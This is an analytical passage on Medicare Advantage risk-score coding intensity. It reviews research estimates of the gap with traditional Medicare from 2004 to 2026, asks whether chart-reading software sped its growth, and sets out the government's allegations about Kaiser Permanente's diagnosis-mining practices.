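When Geruso and Layton allowed for a longer delay, they found an effect of 4.1 percent after one year and a further 4.6 percent after two, or 8.7 percent in total. Plans may find more diagnoses the longer they have a member, or the second-year increase may reflect a delay in scoring. People who have just turned 65 need a full calendar year of diagnoses before CMS gives them a diagnosis-based score, so their extra codes can take two years to affect the county's average. The national data can't separate the two explanations.

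Geruso and Layton used Massachusetts insurance claims from 2010 to 2013 to follow people from their employer's insurance at 64 into Medicare at 65. Of these people, 10,337 chose Medicare Advantage and 34,901 chose traditional Medicare with a Medigap policy, a private top-up whose claims repeat the diagnoses on the Medicare claim. The researchers calculated everyone's risk score by the same formula in six-month periods, counting diagnoses without delay. Before 65, the two groups' scores moved in parallel. Afterwards, the Medicare Advantage group's scores rose faster, and three years later the difference had grown by about 10 percent of the pre-Medicare average. This looks like gradual accumulation, though the data cover only people in their sixties in one state. The extra growth averaged 4.7 to 5.8 percent over the whole period after people joined, depending on the statistical model.

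These claims contain only the diagnoses that doctors and hospitals reported. When a plan adds a diagnosis through chart review, it sends the code to CMS without changing the original claim. One large insurer suggested to Geruso and Layton that such additions made up about 20 percent of all submitted diagnoses. Because the claims exclude these additions, a coder or program searching charts after the visit could not have directly produced the gap of roughly 5 percent, although something that prompted the doctor during the visit could have.

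The Massachusetts data also help address an objection to the county method. Doctors who learn to record more diagnoses for their MA patients may start doing the same for everyone else, which would raise the county's average further and make the slope too steep. But MA's share in Massachusetts barely changed between 2008 and 2011, so any such habit had probably already spread. The gap there was still close to the national estimate.

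Geruso and Layton call the whole difference "upcoding", but they think much of it was probably legal. They measured coding intensity, and their data don't show how many of the extra codes the charts supported.

### Plans with closer ties to their doctors

People often summarise the result as "6 to 16 percent". These figures are averages for two kinds of plan, not a margin of error. Plans that no provider owned averaged 6.1 percent, and plans owned by providers such as medical groups and hospitals averaged 15.6 percent. Geruso and Layton suggest that the averages differ because insurers need clinicians to record the diagnoses they want, which is easier to arrange when the doctors and the plan share an owner. Insurers and medical groups told the researchers that integrated plans often paid doctors partly or wholly according to the risk scores their diagnoses produced, and that leaders of large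 groups pressed low-scoring doctors to catch up with their colleagues.

Other types of plan fit the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which usually have the strongest contracts with doctors, had scores about 10 percent above traditional Medicare. Scores were about 7 percent above in preferred provider organisations, which have looser networks, and about 6 percent above in "private fee-for-service" plans. For most of the period, private fee-for-service plans had no network and paid doctors by procedure at Medicare's usual rates, so they could not reward a doctor for diagnoses. The standard errors on these three estimates are nearly 3 points each, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The difference between provider-owned plans and the rest is too large to be due to chance, although the owners may also have run their plans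 differently in other ways.

Hayford and Burns (2018), two Congressional Budget Office economists, found the same order with much more data. In *Medicare Advantage Enrollment and Beneficiary Risk Scores*, they estimated that the coding difference in 2012 was 9.4 to 15.5 percent for HMO members, depending on how long they had been in MA, and 1.8 to 6.6 percent in private fee-for-service plans.

This is hard to explain if searching charts was the main source of extra codes. Private fee-for-service plans were allowed to review charts and send nurses to members' homes, as other plans did, but they still recorded the fewest extra codes. They may have had more trouble getting the charts because they had no contracts with the doctors who kept them. But the simplest explanation is that influence over doctors mattered more than the ability to search charts.

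Geruso and Layton also looked at whether the coding difference was larger where more doctors' offices had adopted electronic health records, and found that it wasn't, to within a small margin. This is only a rough test of software's role, because a vendor can scan paper charts and a plan can hire people to read electronic ones. Still, if programs reading electronic notes had been driving the growth, the coding difference should have been at least somewhat larger where electronic notes were most common.

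### How fast the gap grew

Kronick and Welch, both of the federal health department, tracked the risk scores of all Medicare beneficiaries from 2004 to 2013. They applied the 2004 formula to every year so that changes in the formula could not affect the trend. The average MA score rose from 90 to 109 percent of the traditional Medicare average, or about 2.1 percent a year. Medicare partly adopted a newer formula in 2014, which revised several of the conditions that plans had worked hardest to record. Under the newer formula, the ratio rose from 88 to 102 percent, or about 1.7 percent a year.

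This direct comparison misleads about the size of the gap, and it could also mislead about growth if MA's membership had changed. So Kronick and Welch split the growth among people who stayed in one programme, people who switched, people new to Medicare and people who left it, mostly by dying. The Incidental Economist's *Medicare Advantage upcoding*, a blog post about the paper, quotes their finding that these changes in membership had "virtually no net effect" on the difference in growth. If MA members had been getting sicker, their death rates should have risen relative to other people's, but they did not. Kronick and Welch also estimated health risk from a national survey of Medicare beneficiaries, which neither plans nor doctors fill in. On that measure MA members stayed at about 96 percent of the traditional Medicare level from 2006 to 2011, so the growth came from coding rather than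 from worsening health.

*Getting What We Pay For* (Jacobs and Kronick, 2018) used a different measure for 2008 to 2015, based on prescriptions. It grouped people by the types of drug they took and estimated how much other medical spending each type predicted in traditional Medicare. Prescriptions don't affect the risk score, so a plan can't raise this measure by recording more diagnoses.

Government estimates from the period are mostly lower. *Effects of Medicare Advantage Enrollment on Beneficiary Risk Scores* (Burns and Hayford, 2017) reviews several of them. CMS found that MA members' scores grew 1.75 percent faster for each year of membership between 2004 and 2007. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the coding difference for 2010 at 4.2 percent. A year earlier it had estimated 4.8 to 7.1 percent for 2010, according to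 Kronick and Welch. Both agencies compared people who stayed in MA with people who stayed in traditional Medicare. Such comparisons of growth don't show how much the same person's scores would differ between the two programmes, as Geruso and Layton point out. MedPAC followed people who switched, and found an increase of at least 6 percent in the first year of MA membership and another 2 percent for each further year. It estimated a total difference of about 10 percent for 2015.

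Hayford and Burns followed switchers too, and their paper separates two kinds of growth that are easy to confuse. They started with people who were in traditional Medicare in 2008, of whom 2.3 million later moved to MA and 21 million stayed. Each person served as their own baseline, so lasting differences in health between the groups dropped out. They then estimated two quantities:

- The effect of being in MA at all was 5.3 percentage points in 2009, 6.7 in 2010, 7.0 in 2011 and 8.0 in 2012. It applied to everyone in MA that year, including people who had just joined.
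- Each further year in MA added 1.2 points.

Someone who joined in 2009 therefore scored 8.0 + (3 × 1.2) = 11.6 percent higher in 2012 than they would have in traditional Medicare, and someone who joined in 2012 scored 8.0 percent higher. The 1.2 points are the amount one member's gap grows with each year of membership, though they are sometimes mistaken for the annual growth of the whole gap. Because new members keep joining, this part of the gap doesn't grow unless the average length of membership does. The effect that applied to all members grew by an average of 0.9 points a year.

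Hayford and Burns suggest that the growth came from doctors getting better at recording conditions, from insurers with heavy coding winning more customers, or from technology improving or becoming cheap enough for more insurers to use. They did not test the technology explanation, but it fits the pattern well enough, since cheaper software would have raised scores for new and old members alike. They lean towards the explanation based on doctors, partly because the effects were larger in HMOs and partly because of the results for people who changed insurer. If the 1.2 points a year had come from an insurer's own files on a member, the gain should have depended on staying with that insurer. In their final analysis it didn't. The 2017 working paper had found that it did, but it had counted people as changing insurer when their insurer had only closed one plan and moved them to another. The final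 result is weak evidence, because 81 percent of those who joined MA from 2009 to 2011 never changed insurer, which makes the effect of time in MA hard to separate from the effect of time with one insurer.

The yearly figures from 2009 to 2012 don't show a burst of coding from a new incentive that died away once plans had found the easy diagnoses, and the difference between MA and traditional Medicare scores was still increasing when Hayford and Burns repeated the analysis for 2010 to 2014. *Projected Coding Intensity In Medicare Advantage Could Increase Medicare Spending* puts the growth of MA scores relative to traditional Medicare's at about 1.5 percent a year over roughly a decade. Together with Kronick and Welch's rates, that suggests relative growth of 1.5 to 2 percent a year before language software was common. Later growth has to exceed that rate before anyone can attribute it to the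 software.

### How plans found the extra diagnoses

Doctors left many diagnoses unrecorded, so plans had plenty to find. Kronick and Welch cite an analysis of people in traditional Medicare whose doctors had recorded quadriplegia. A year later, only 61 percent of them had the diagnosis on record, though few of the others could have recovered. In MA, each missing code would have cost the plan money.

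A plan could find most of the missing diagnoses without reading any notes. It could compare this year's diagnosis codes with last year's, list the members whose chronic conditions no longer appeared, and send the list to the doctor. Geruso and Layton describe a version in which the plan's system filled in the doctor's notes in advance with the patient's earlier diagnoses, so a condition, once recorded, was likely to stay on record indefinitely. This software is simple, works on codes already in a database, and repeats mistaken diagnoses as readily as correct ones.

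If a member had not seen a doctor that year, the plan needed a visit before it could submit any diagnoses. It could telephone and urge the member to book one, or send a nurse or doctor to the member's home. Home visits might include questions about medical history, a blood or urine test and a look through the medicine cabinet, according to Johnson's 2015 presentation to MedPAC, *Medicare Advantage coding intensity and health risk assessments*. CMS said in 2014 that outside contractors usually supplied the staff, and that there was "little evidence" that members' own doctors used the findings. Plans still had a financial reason to pay for the visits, because the diagnoses recorded there counted toward their payments for another year.

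Insurers also influenced doctors' coding directly. They tied some medical groups' pay to risk scores and trained the groups' billing staff to choose codes, and they could pick doctors who already coded heavily when they built a network. Lower charges for routine visits brought members in more often, which gave doctors more chances to record diagnoses. In Massachusetts, joining MA made people more likely to use any care in a six-month period. But the gap in risk scores remained when Geruso and Layton looked only at periods in which people had received care, so extra visits did not fully explain it.

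Chart review was one of these methods and was already a business. Kronick and Welch noted in 2014 that vendors who helped plans raise their scores were advertising high returns on investment. Geruso and Layton give the example of a contractor who charges $1.00 for work that brings in $1.50 of extra payment. They expect any insurer would accept that offer, whether in a competitive market or a monopoly.

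### When software began to read the charts

This evidence doesn't show that people read all the charts. Geruso and Layton write that insurers could review charts "automatically or manually", and that they used "various software tools" to scan medical records for diagnoses missing from the claims. They base their account of insurers' methods on investigative reporting, statements by CMS and their own conversations with insurers and medical groups. They don't say when insurers used the software, and the passage comes from a 2018 revision of a paper whose data end in 2011 (2013 for Massachusetts). They also don't say what kind of software it was, so it could have been keyword search or NLP.

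Some plans were buying text-reading software by the late 2010s, judging by the HHS Office of Inspector General's study of 2016 records. Some had probably bought it earlier, since researchers had been testing such programs for years. The dates for in-house use are no more certain. The government alleges that Kaiser used data mining on patients' records, but data mining can mean anything from a query on old codes to a program that reads notes. The timing is clear only for large language models, which no insurer could have been using in 2015.

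The data behind the estimates can't settle the question either, because a risk score doesn't show whether a coder or a program found the diagnosis, and none of the researchers had a list of the tools each insurer used. A plan that ran keyword searches in 2010 looks the same in the data as one whose staff read every page.

Even if software had done every chart review before 2015, most of the coding difference would probably still need another explanation, because the Massachusetts gap was nearly as large as the national one and included no chart-review diagnoses. The comparison is rough, since it sets people in their sixties in one state against the whole country. It also doesn't rule out an effect from software that influenced doctors directly, such as the pre-filled notes, but those required only a database and last year's codes, with no understanding of language.

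The uncertainty matters more when these years are used as a baseline. If rule-based programs were already spreading by 2010, they caused some of the 1.5 to 2 percent annual growth, and comparing later growth with that figure would understate what software has added since 2004. If they arrived mostly after 2015, the baseline does not have this problem. Adoption was probably gradual, with large insurers buying tools years before small ones, so any single starting date will be wrong for many plans.

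## Coding growth since language software spread

By the late 2010s at least some MA plans were paying for software that reads charts, and large language models became widely available at the end of 2022. If either had sharply increased the number of recorded diagnoses, the gap between MA and traditional Medicare risk scores should then have widened faster than its earlier rate of 1.5 to 2 percent a year. MedPAC, which has used a single method to estimate the gap for every year since 2015, estimates that it grew from 8 percent in 2016 to 17 percent in 2022. That is a large increase, but the gap grew no faster than before.

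### How MedPAC measures the gap

MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status (whether they live long-term in a nursing home) are equally ill on average, whichever programme they are in. It counts any remaining difference in their risk scores as coding. The method, which MedPAC adopted in 2023 from a paper by Kronick and Chua (2021), divides one ratio by another:

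coding intensity = (MA risk score ÷ traditional Medicare risk score) ÷ (MA demographic score ÷ traditional Medicare demographic score) − 1

The risk scores in the first ratio are the ones CMS uses for payment, and they take diagnoses into account. The demographic scores come from a separate model that MedPAC fits to traditional Medicare's spending each year. That model sorts people into 96 groups by age, sex and status and ignores their diagnoses, so a plan can't raise its members' demographic scores by coding more.

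In 2024, MA members with diagnosis-based scores averaged 1.186. The traditional Medicare average was 1.028, after MedPAC weighted it to match MA's mix of Medicaid and nursing-home members. The ratio of the two is 1.153. Average demographic scores were almost identical, at 1.004 and 1.005, for a ratio of 0.999. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an estimated coding difference of 15.4 percent for these members. MedPAC assumes no coding difference for people new to Medicare, who don't yet have diagnosis-based scores, and this lowers the overall estimate to 14.7 percent. After CMS's 5.9 percent deduction, MA scores were still 7.9 percent above traditional Medicare's (1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079).

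Because the two demographic scores are so close, nearly all of the estimate is the difference in average risk scores, so it depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups are equally ill. A conference poster, MedPAC (2026), lists as a limitation that if MA members are sicker than other people of the same age, sex and status, the method will count their extra illness as coding. After comments from its own commissioners and others, MedPAC tried adding race and the reason a person first qualified for Medicare (age, disability or kidney failure) to the demographic model. Adding race raised the 2024 estimate by 0.6 or 0.7 points, depending on the formula, and no version moved it by more than one point. These tests suggest that omitting those variables had little effect on the estimate, but they can't rule out a difference in health that none of the variables captures.

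Other methods give better evidence on that. MedPAC used to match groups of people by age, sex and length of enrolment and compare how fast their scores grew. This older method put the cumulative difference by 2021 at 10.8 percent, or 13.2 percent after a revision that accounted for more of their characteristics, according to MedPAC (2023). The demographic method gives 13 percent for the same year. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (Curto and colleagues, 2025) found 8.4 percent for 2014, using a method that controls for differences in death rates. Jacobs and Layton (2025) studied people who switched from traditional Medicare to MA and estimated 18.6 percent for 2021, according to MedPAC. So the demographic method may be wrong about the level, but its estimate isn't obviously too high.

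### The estimates from 2015 to 2026

MedPAC's estimates are below. The second column gives the year of the diagnoses, because each year's payments depend on the previous year's diagnoses. A change in coding in one year therefore affects payments in the next.

| Payment year | Year of diagnoses | Coding intensity | After CMS's deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2014 | 10% | 4% |
| 2016 | 2015 | 8% | 2% |
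| 2017 | 2016 | 8% | 2% |
| 2018 | 2017 | 10% | 3% |
| 2019 | 2018 | 11% | 4% |
| 2020 | 2019 | 12% | 5% |
| 2021 | 2020 | 13% | 7% |
| 2022 | 2021 | 17% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2022 | 17% | 10% |
| 2024 | 2023 | 14% | 8% |
| 2025 (projected) | 2024 | 12% | 6% |
| 2026 (projected) | 2025 | 10% | 4% |

The fall in coding intensity after 2023 comes from V28, under which many of the diagnoses plans record no longer pay, and does not mean that plans recorded fewer. MedPAC estimates that coding intensity would have been about 18 percent in 2024, slightly higher than the year before, if CMS had kept V24. *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, a blog post from Georgetown CHIR, a health insurance research centre, warns against reading the drop as a sign that V28 has solved the problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, says that the gap has tended to grow whenever policy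 stays the same.

The projections are much less certain than the estimates. In March 2025, MedPAC projected 16.4 percent for 2025. A year later it cut the figure to 12.5 percent. V28 scores that were lower than expected accounted for 1.8 points of the cut, a slower recent trend for another 1.8, and a technical change for 0.3. MedPAC assumes that underlying coding grows 0.7 points a year in its figures for 2025 and 2026, so they can't be used as evidence of how fast coding is growing now.

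### The dispute over the level

In January 2026, Albanese and colleagues, a group that included CMS leaders, published an estimate that coding intensity in 2022 was 1.5 to 2 percent after CMS's deduction. MedPAC's figure for that year is 10 percent. Becker's compares the two figures in *7 Medicare Advantage numbers to know in 2026* (2026), as does Buck (2026) in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for MA. Buck writes that the CMS analysis "raises serious questions about MedPAC's methodology and conclusions".

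The memo leaves out that the two estimates use different formulas. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that Albanese and colleagues used 2022 diagnoses to estimate how large the gap would have been under V28. MedPAC's 10 percent uses V24, the formula in force that year. KFF makes the same distinction.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps reconcile the numbers. Albanese and colleagues found that V28 would roughly halve the gap before the deduction. Half of MedPAC's 17 percent is 8.5 percent, and the deduction brings that down to about 2 percent (1.085 × 0.941 = 1.021). In a letter to CMS, Arnold Ventures (2026) adds that CMS found the same difference for 2022 as MedPAC when it used the same method. Arnold Ventures is a philanthropy that supports tighter MA payment and helped fund KFF's brief, so the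 two sources aren't fully independent, but the calculation doesn't rely on either.

Before it had actual V28 scores, MedPAC estimated that V28 would have lowered coding intensity by an average of 7.7 points over 2021 to 2023. Subtracting 7.7 from 17 leaves 9.3 percent, or about 3 percent after the deduction. The remaining disagreement about 2022 may then be about one point, rather than the eight the memo implies.

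*CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), by the insurers' trade association AHIP, points out that CMS kept its deduction at the legal minimum for 2026 and called that minimum "sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns". AHIP treats this as a rejection of MedPAC's estimate, which was then about 16 percent for 2025. But the passage AHIP quotes contains no competing estimate, and the size of the deduction is weak evidence of the size of the gap. MedPAC has since cut its 2025 estimate to 12 percent using newer data, so AHIP appears to have been right that 16 percent was too high.

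Buck also cites a report in which the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, says that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024. That criticism is about total payments, which include the effect of favourable selection (MA attracts people who cost less than their risk scores predict). MedPAC estimates that effect separately from coding. For coding alone, the revised version of the old method and the new method give nearly the same estimate for 2021. MedPAC has also recalculated every year from 2015 with the new method, so the switch can't have produced the rise after 2016.

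These objections have little bearing on the trend. Albanese and colleagues looked at a single year. If MedPAC's method overstates the gap by the same amount every year, subtracting one year from another cancels the error. The error would create a false trend only if it grew, as it would if MA members became steadily sicker relative to other people of the same age, sex and status. That is possible, because MA's share of eligible people rose from 37 percent in 2018 to 54 percent in 2024, and the newcomers may differ from earlier members. But to explain a rise in the gap from 8 to 17 percent, MA members' relative health would have had to worsen by about 8 percent in six years. Jacobs and Layton's study of people who switched programmes also points to a large coding difference by 2021.

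The CMS estimate of 1.5 to 2 percent for 2022 is consistent with MedPAC's 4 percent for 2026, and KFF suggests this is because coding intensity grows over time. But MedPAC already assumed such growth in its estimate, so the match doesn't confirm that the growth happened.

### Whether growth sped up

The early and late estimates use different units. Kronick and colleagues (2025), whose results MedPAC summarises, applied the demographic method to encounter data, the records of members' care that plans send to CMS. They found coding intensity of 10.1 percent in 2016 and 17.4 percent in 2021, a rise of 7.3 points, or about 1.5 points a year. Most of the early studies report the percentage by which MA scores outgrew traditional Medicare's. Measured that way, MA scores rose from 1.101 to 1.174 times the traditional Medicare score, or 1.3 percent a year. The table converts the other figures the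 same way.

| Payment years | What the estimate compares | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | Average scores, with the formula held fixed | 1.7 to 2.1% |
| 2008–2015 | Scores, controlling for health as measured by prescriptions (Jacobs and Kronick) | about 1% |
| 2016–2021 | Demographic method, encounter data (Kronick and colleagues) | 1.3% |
| 2016–2021 | Demographic method, payment scores (MedPAC) | 0.9% |
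| 2016–2022 | The same | 1.3% |
| 2023–2024 | The same, under V24 only | 0.6% |

*Projected Coding Intensity In Medicare Advantage Could Increase Medicare Spending* gives a figure of 1.5 percent a year, which is in the middle of the early range. Hayford and Burns's figure of 1.2 points doesn't belong in the table because it measures the gain from each additional year of membership, not the growth of the whole gap.

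Coding growth since 2016 has been slower than the early comparison of average scores found, and about the same as the early estimate that controlled for health. The methods differ too much to tell whether growth sped up slightly, such as from 1 percent a year to 1.3 percent. A doubling would probably be visible, and there is no sign of one.

The choice of starting year also matters. The gap in 2016 was unusually small because CMS had just finished phasing in V22, an earlier version of the formula, which MedPAC estimates had reduced coding intensity by about 2.5 points. In 2017, CMS began to account for Medicaid eligibility more accurately, which lowered it by about another point. From 2015 to 2022, the gap grew by 7 points. Adding back the full 3.5 points from the two changes gives 10.5 points, which is too high because part of V22's effect came before 2015. The underlying growth was therefore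 between 1 and 1.5 points a year.

MedPAC also saw coding intensity grow faster than usual between 2014 and 2015, while V22 was being phased in. It attributes this to plans and doctors adapting to a new list of diagnoses that count toward payment. Some of the growth after 2016 may have been the same adjustment continuing, in which case even less of it could be due to new tools.

The apparent slowdown to 0.7 points, or 0.6 percent, from 2023 to 2024 is hard to interpret for three reasons. The figure covers a single year. MedPAC considers its 2023 estimate atypical because of the pandemic, and if that estimate was too high, the growth from it to 2024 is too low. Plans also knew in 2023 that V28 was coming, so they had less reason to pursue conditions that only V24 paid for. A plan that moved its coders and software from those conditions to ones V28 pays for would show slow growth under V24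 even if it was searching just as hard.

### Explaining the rise to 2022

The largest single increase in MedPAC's series is from 13 percent in 2021 to 17 percent in 2022. Large language models are unlikely to explain it, because payments for 2022 depended on diagnoses from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Plans could have reviewed their 2021 charts again with newer software before CMS stopped accepting additions, but very few could have used a large language model to do it. Older kinds of NLP were available throughout and could explain the increase, as could several other factors.

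The pandemic could have widened the coding gap between MA and traditional Medicare. A chronic condition counts only if someone records it again each year, so when patients stopped seeing their doctors in 2020, their diagnoses lapsed. MA plans had more ways to respond than traditional Medicare did, including video visits and home assessments, and they had a strong financial reason to get members back to the doctor in 2021. But if missed visits were the whole explanation, the gap should have narrowed again as traditional Medicare's patients returned to their doctors. It stayed at 17 percent in 2023 and would have been about 18 percent in 2024 under V24. Either the pandemic led to lasting changes in what plans do, such as more home and video assessments, or something else also contributed.

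CMS used to take diagnoses partly from an older system, in which plans submitted them separately from the encounter records. It phased that system out between 2016 and 2021, so 2022 was the first year in which nearly all plans' scores came from encounter data alone. A change in data source can produce a sudden step that doesn't reverse, like the one in MedPAC's series.

Kronick and colleagues' results give this some support. They used encounter data throughout, and their estimates are higher than MedPAC's by about 2 percentage points in 2016 and 4 in 2021. If encounter data gave higher scores, MedPAC's estimate would have risen towards theirs as CMS completed the switch. It reached 17 percent in 2022, almost exactly their figure for 2021. But the calculations may also differ in other ways. For example, MedPAC leaves out Puerto Rico, which lowers its estimates by about a point.

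*Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), which covered 697 contracts offered by 193 insurers, also puts the 2021 level higher than MedPAC does. According to AJMC (2025), it found that risk scores in 2021 were 0.19 higher than they would have been with traditional Medicare's coding, a difference worth $33 billion. MedPAC's estimate is $21 billion for 2021 and doesn't reach $33 billion until 2022. Counting Jacobs and Layton's 18.6 percent, three estimates for 2021 are well above MedPAC's 13 percent. The studies draw on much of the same federal data, so they don't confirm one another as strongly as separate surveys would. Still, they suggest that much of the apparent jump in 2022 had happened earlier and more gradually.

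CMS replaced the V22 payment formula with V24 in the years leading up to 2022, which may also have changed the gap. MedPAC's series uses each year's payment formula, so it mixes changes in coding with changes in what CMS pays for.

Average coding intensity can rise when the mix of MA members changes, even if no plan changes its coding. MedPAC estimates coding intensity in 2024 at 13.5 percent for members without Medicaid, 18.4 percent for those with full Medicaid benefits and 25.9 percent for those with partial benefits, so the average rises if more Medicaid members join MA. But the effect is small. In MedPAC's 2024 figures, moving 10 percent of all members from the non-Medicaid group to the two Medicaid groups raises the overall estimate by about one percentage point.

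Health risk assessments and chart reviews together produced about half of coding intensity in 2023, so more of either would widen the gap. KFF reports that chart reviews added diagnoses that raised the payment for one in six MA members, and that studies consistently find chart reviews to be the main source of higher coding in MA. A plan can do more health risk assessments by sending more nurses to members' homes, without any software that reads text. Chart reviews are harder to separate from software, because software that makes searching charts cheaper gives insurers a good reason to do more reviews. An insurer that doubled its chart reviews would fit both explanations equally well, whether it did so after buying an NLP program or by hiring coders.

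Data on dialysis patients provide limited evidence against the idea that software raised coding everywhere. CMS uses a separate formula for these patients, which also counts diagnoses. MedPAC estimates their coding intensity at 9 percent in 2015, 12 percent in 2019 and 2020, and 8 percent in 2023 and 2024. The same insurers cover them, presumably with the same chart-review tools, but coding intensity was no higher in 2024 than in 2015. Software could still have raised coding for other members, because dialysis patients see clinicians several times a week and probably have few unrecorded conditions left to find. The mix of dialysis patients in MA may also have shifted after a change in the law let many more of them join from 2021. At most, the comparison shows that owning the software isn't enough to raise scores, and that there must also be missing diagnoses to find or unsupported ones that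 nobody rejects.

### Why the trend can't show what software did

Software could have had a substantial effect without causing a clear break. Suppose chart-review software permanently raised each adopting plan's scores by 3 percent, and plans adopted it at an even pace over ten years. The national gap would then grow by an extra 0.3 points a year. MedPAC publishes its series in whole percentages, so rounding alone could hide much of that growth over a short period, and the differences between methods are larger than 0.3 points. Yet once every plan had the software, the 3 percent increase would be worth about $16 billion a year, based on MedPAC's estimate that MA members would cost $540 billion in traditional Medicare in 2026.

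Software could also have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed as plans ran out of diagnoses that were easy to find. MedPAC reports that in Jacobs and Layton's study, risk scores rose rapidly from one group of new MA members to the next. That would fit insurers getting better at finding diagnoses soon after someone joins. Software could have caused such an improvement, but so could a larger home-visit programme or new contracts with doctors.

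Coding in traditional Medicare can also hide an effect of software. Some doctors in accountable care organisations may use software to record more diagnoses. If a tool raised recorded illness by 2 percent in both programmes, MedPAC's method would detect none of the increase.

These problems would matter less if the public data recorded how each diagnosis was found. CMS's encounter data identify chart-review records, so researchers can tell that a diagnosis came from a later search of the chart. The records don't appear to show whether a coder or a program found it, or what kind of program. Comparing the growth of chart-review diagnoses with that of other diagnoses would help, but it still wouldn't separate the work of people from that of software.

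Adoption dates would be more useful than the national trend. CMS calculates risk scores for each MA contract, so a researcher who knew when each insurer began using a particular program could compare the scores of its contracts before and after, and compare them with those of insurers that hadn't yet adopted one. The comparison would have to account for whatever else the insurer did at the time, such as paying doctors more to record diagnoses. It would be more reliable if the timing of adoption had nothing to do with the insurer's plans, such as when a vendor installs the same program in different regions in different years.

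Insurers and their vendors hold those dates. CMS could collect the information itself by adding a field to each chart-review record for how the diagnosis was found. The field would still miss software that prompts a doctor during a visit.

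## What court cases show about who set the targets

Unlike payment data, lawsuits can sometimes show who decided what an insurer's software would look for, because lawyers obtain emails, training slides and coding instructions that a firm would otherwise keep to itself. Most of the relevant suits come under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against cheating the government on payments. An employee who knows of false claims can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money the government recovers. The Justice Department then decides whether to take over all or part of the suit.

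The most detailed record concerns Kaiser Permanente, a California-based organisation whose health plans and medical groups work closely together. Ronda Osinek, a Kaiser coder, filed the first suit in 2013, and the court later combined it with five others, according to Georgetown Law. The government joined in part in 2021. Kaiser settled before trial in January 2026, so the practices described below are what the government and the whistleblowers alleged, though they often quoted Kaiser's own documents.

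### Kaiser's risk-score targets

The Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) alleges that Kaiser's national Medicare finance department told each region every year what its members' average risk score should be. The target was generally the region's past score plus some "points" of 0.01 each. According to the complaint, internal training material valued one point across all of Kaiser at more than $62 million, and by 2015 Kaiser put it at more than $80 million. Each region had to draw up a plan for reaching its target, and the finance department shared successful methods with other regions. Some doctors objected that this created a culture of meeting the target "at any cost".

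If the government described the process correctly, Kaiser's finance staff set the targets first, and the regions then looked for diagnoses to meet them. An insurer may forecast its risk scores for budgeting, but a forecast only estimates how many diagnoses will turn up, and regions don't need a plan to meet it.

In 2004, most Kaiser regions had average risk scores of around 0.90. By 2014, Kaiser's average was 1.16, up 29 percent, or about 2.6 percent a year. That seems somewhat faster than in MA as a whole. Kronick and Welch found relative growth of about 2.1 percent a year there, though they held the payment formula fixed. Based on Geruso and Layton's results, we would expect faster growth at an insurer with such close ties to its doctors.

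The government's accusation covers only a small part of this increase. The Department of Justice alleged that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser added roughly half a million diagnoses to medical records after the visits and received about $1 billion for them, or about $100 million a year. A rise of 26 points, at $62 million to $80 million per point, would be worth $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion a year. So the late additions can explain only about a twentieth of the extra revenue. The rest presumably came from diagnoses that doctors recorded at the visit, many of them from lists that Kaiser had shown the doctors. The government didn't claim that those diagnoses were false.

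At a meeting in October 2006, Kaiser executives estimated that old diagnoses nobody had recorded again that year were a $400 million opportunity. They told each region to cut the number of such diagnoses by two-thirds in 2006 and the remainder by two-thirds in 2007. Finding them required a search for earlier diagnoses, which took little understanding of language.

### What Kaiser's programs searched for

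Kaiser allegedly had several ways of finding diagnoses, and software did the searching in all but one:

| Method | What it looked for | Who or what searched |
|---|---|---|
| "Refresh" | Diagnoses from the past few years, typically three, that no doctor had recorded this year | Algorithms |
| Data mining | New diagnoses suggested by key words, test results, drugs and other signs | Algorithms |
| Natural language processing | New diagnoses suggested by the wording of the notes | More sophisticated algorithms |
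| Colorado chart review | New diagnoses from a list of more than 50 paying conditions | Doctors paid to read charts |

"Data mining" at Kaiser ranged from reviving old diagnoses to interpreting notes. The medical group in Southern California developed the NLP software, and Kaiser eventually extended it to every region. The government described the software in a single paragraph, gave no date for it, and treated it as another form of data mining with the same purpose as the rest.

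Two rules determined what this software could find. The first was that a condition had to bring in money. When two auditors in Northern California discussed mining the records for a condition associated with a deadly cancer, a manager replied that Kaiser's strategy was to explore only conditions in the government's payment formulas. Finding that condition would have brought in no money, though a doctor might have wanted to know about it.

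The second rule was that the patient also had to be someone for whom added diagnoses would raise Kaiser's payments. Kaiser treated some people in traditional Medicare, where it lacked that incentive, and it allegedly did not run its data-mining algorithms on their records. That is good evidence about the purpose of the search, though it doesn't show how many mistakes the software would have made on those patients.

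The Colorado chart review offers another comparison because people did the searching. The plan paid doctors to look for conditions that no physician had ever diagnosed in the patient. They worked from a "review grid" that listed only conditions with payment categories, and Kaiser changed the grid when Medicare changed its payment formula. The reviewers had instructions not to pursue a new diagnosis in the same category as one already on file, because a second diagnosis in one category pays nothing. A training slide used the words "Diagnoses = Revenue" to explain the programme's timing.

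So human reviewers and algorithms had almost the same instructions. This fits much better with Kaiser having one aim and using both software and people to review records for it, including doctors where they were worth paying. It is hard to reconcile with the software having introduced a new aim.

It is harder to tell who or what caused the errors. According to the Department of Justice, the algorithms often missed evidence against a diagnosis. If a patient had once had a high body mass index, an algorithm might keep suggesting obesity after the patient had lost weight. Kaiser might also run an algorithm in January on the previous year's records, see the patient in June, and then ask the doctor about the January suggestion without checking what happened at the visit. In one example, an orthopaedic physician assistant examined a patient's painful knee and recorded that the patient was obese.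 The refresh programme led him to add malnutrition to the record of that visit. The patient's primary care doctor, whom Kaiser had also prompted, had recorded that the patient did not have malnutrition. Kaiser submitted the code and Medicare paid for it.

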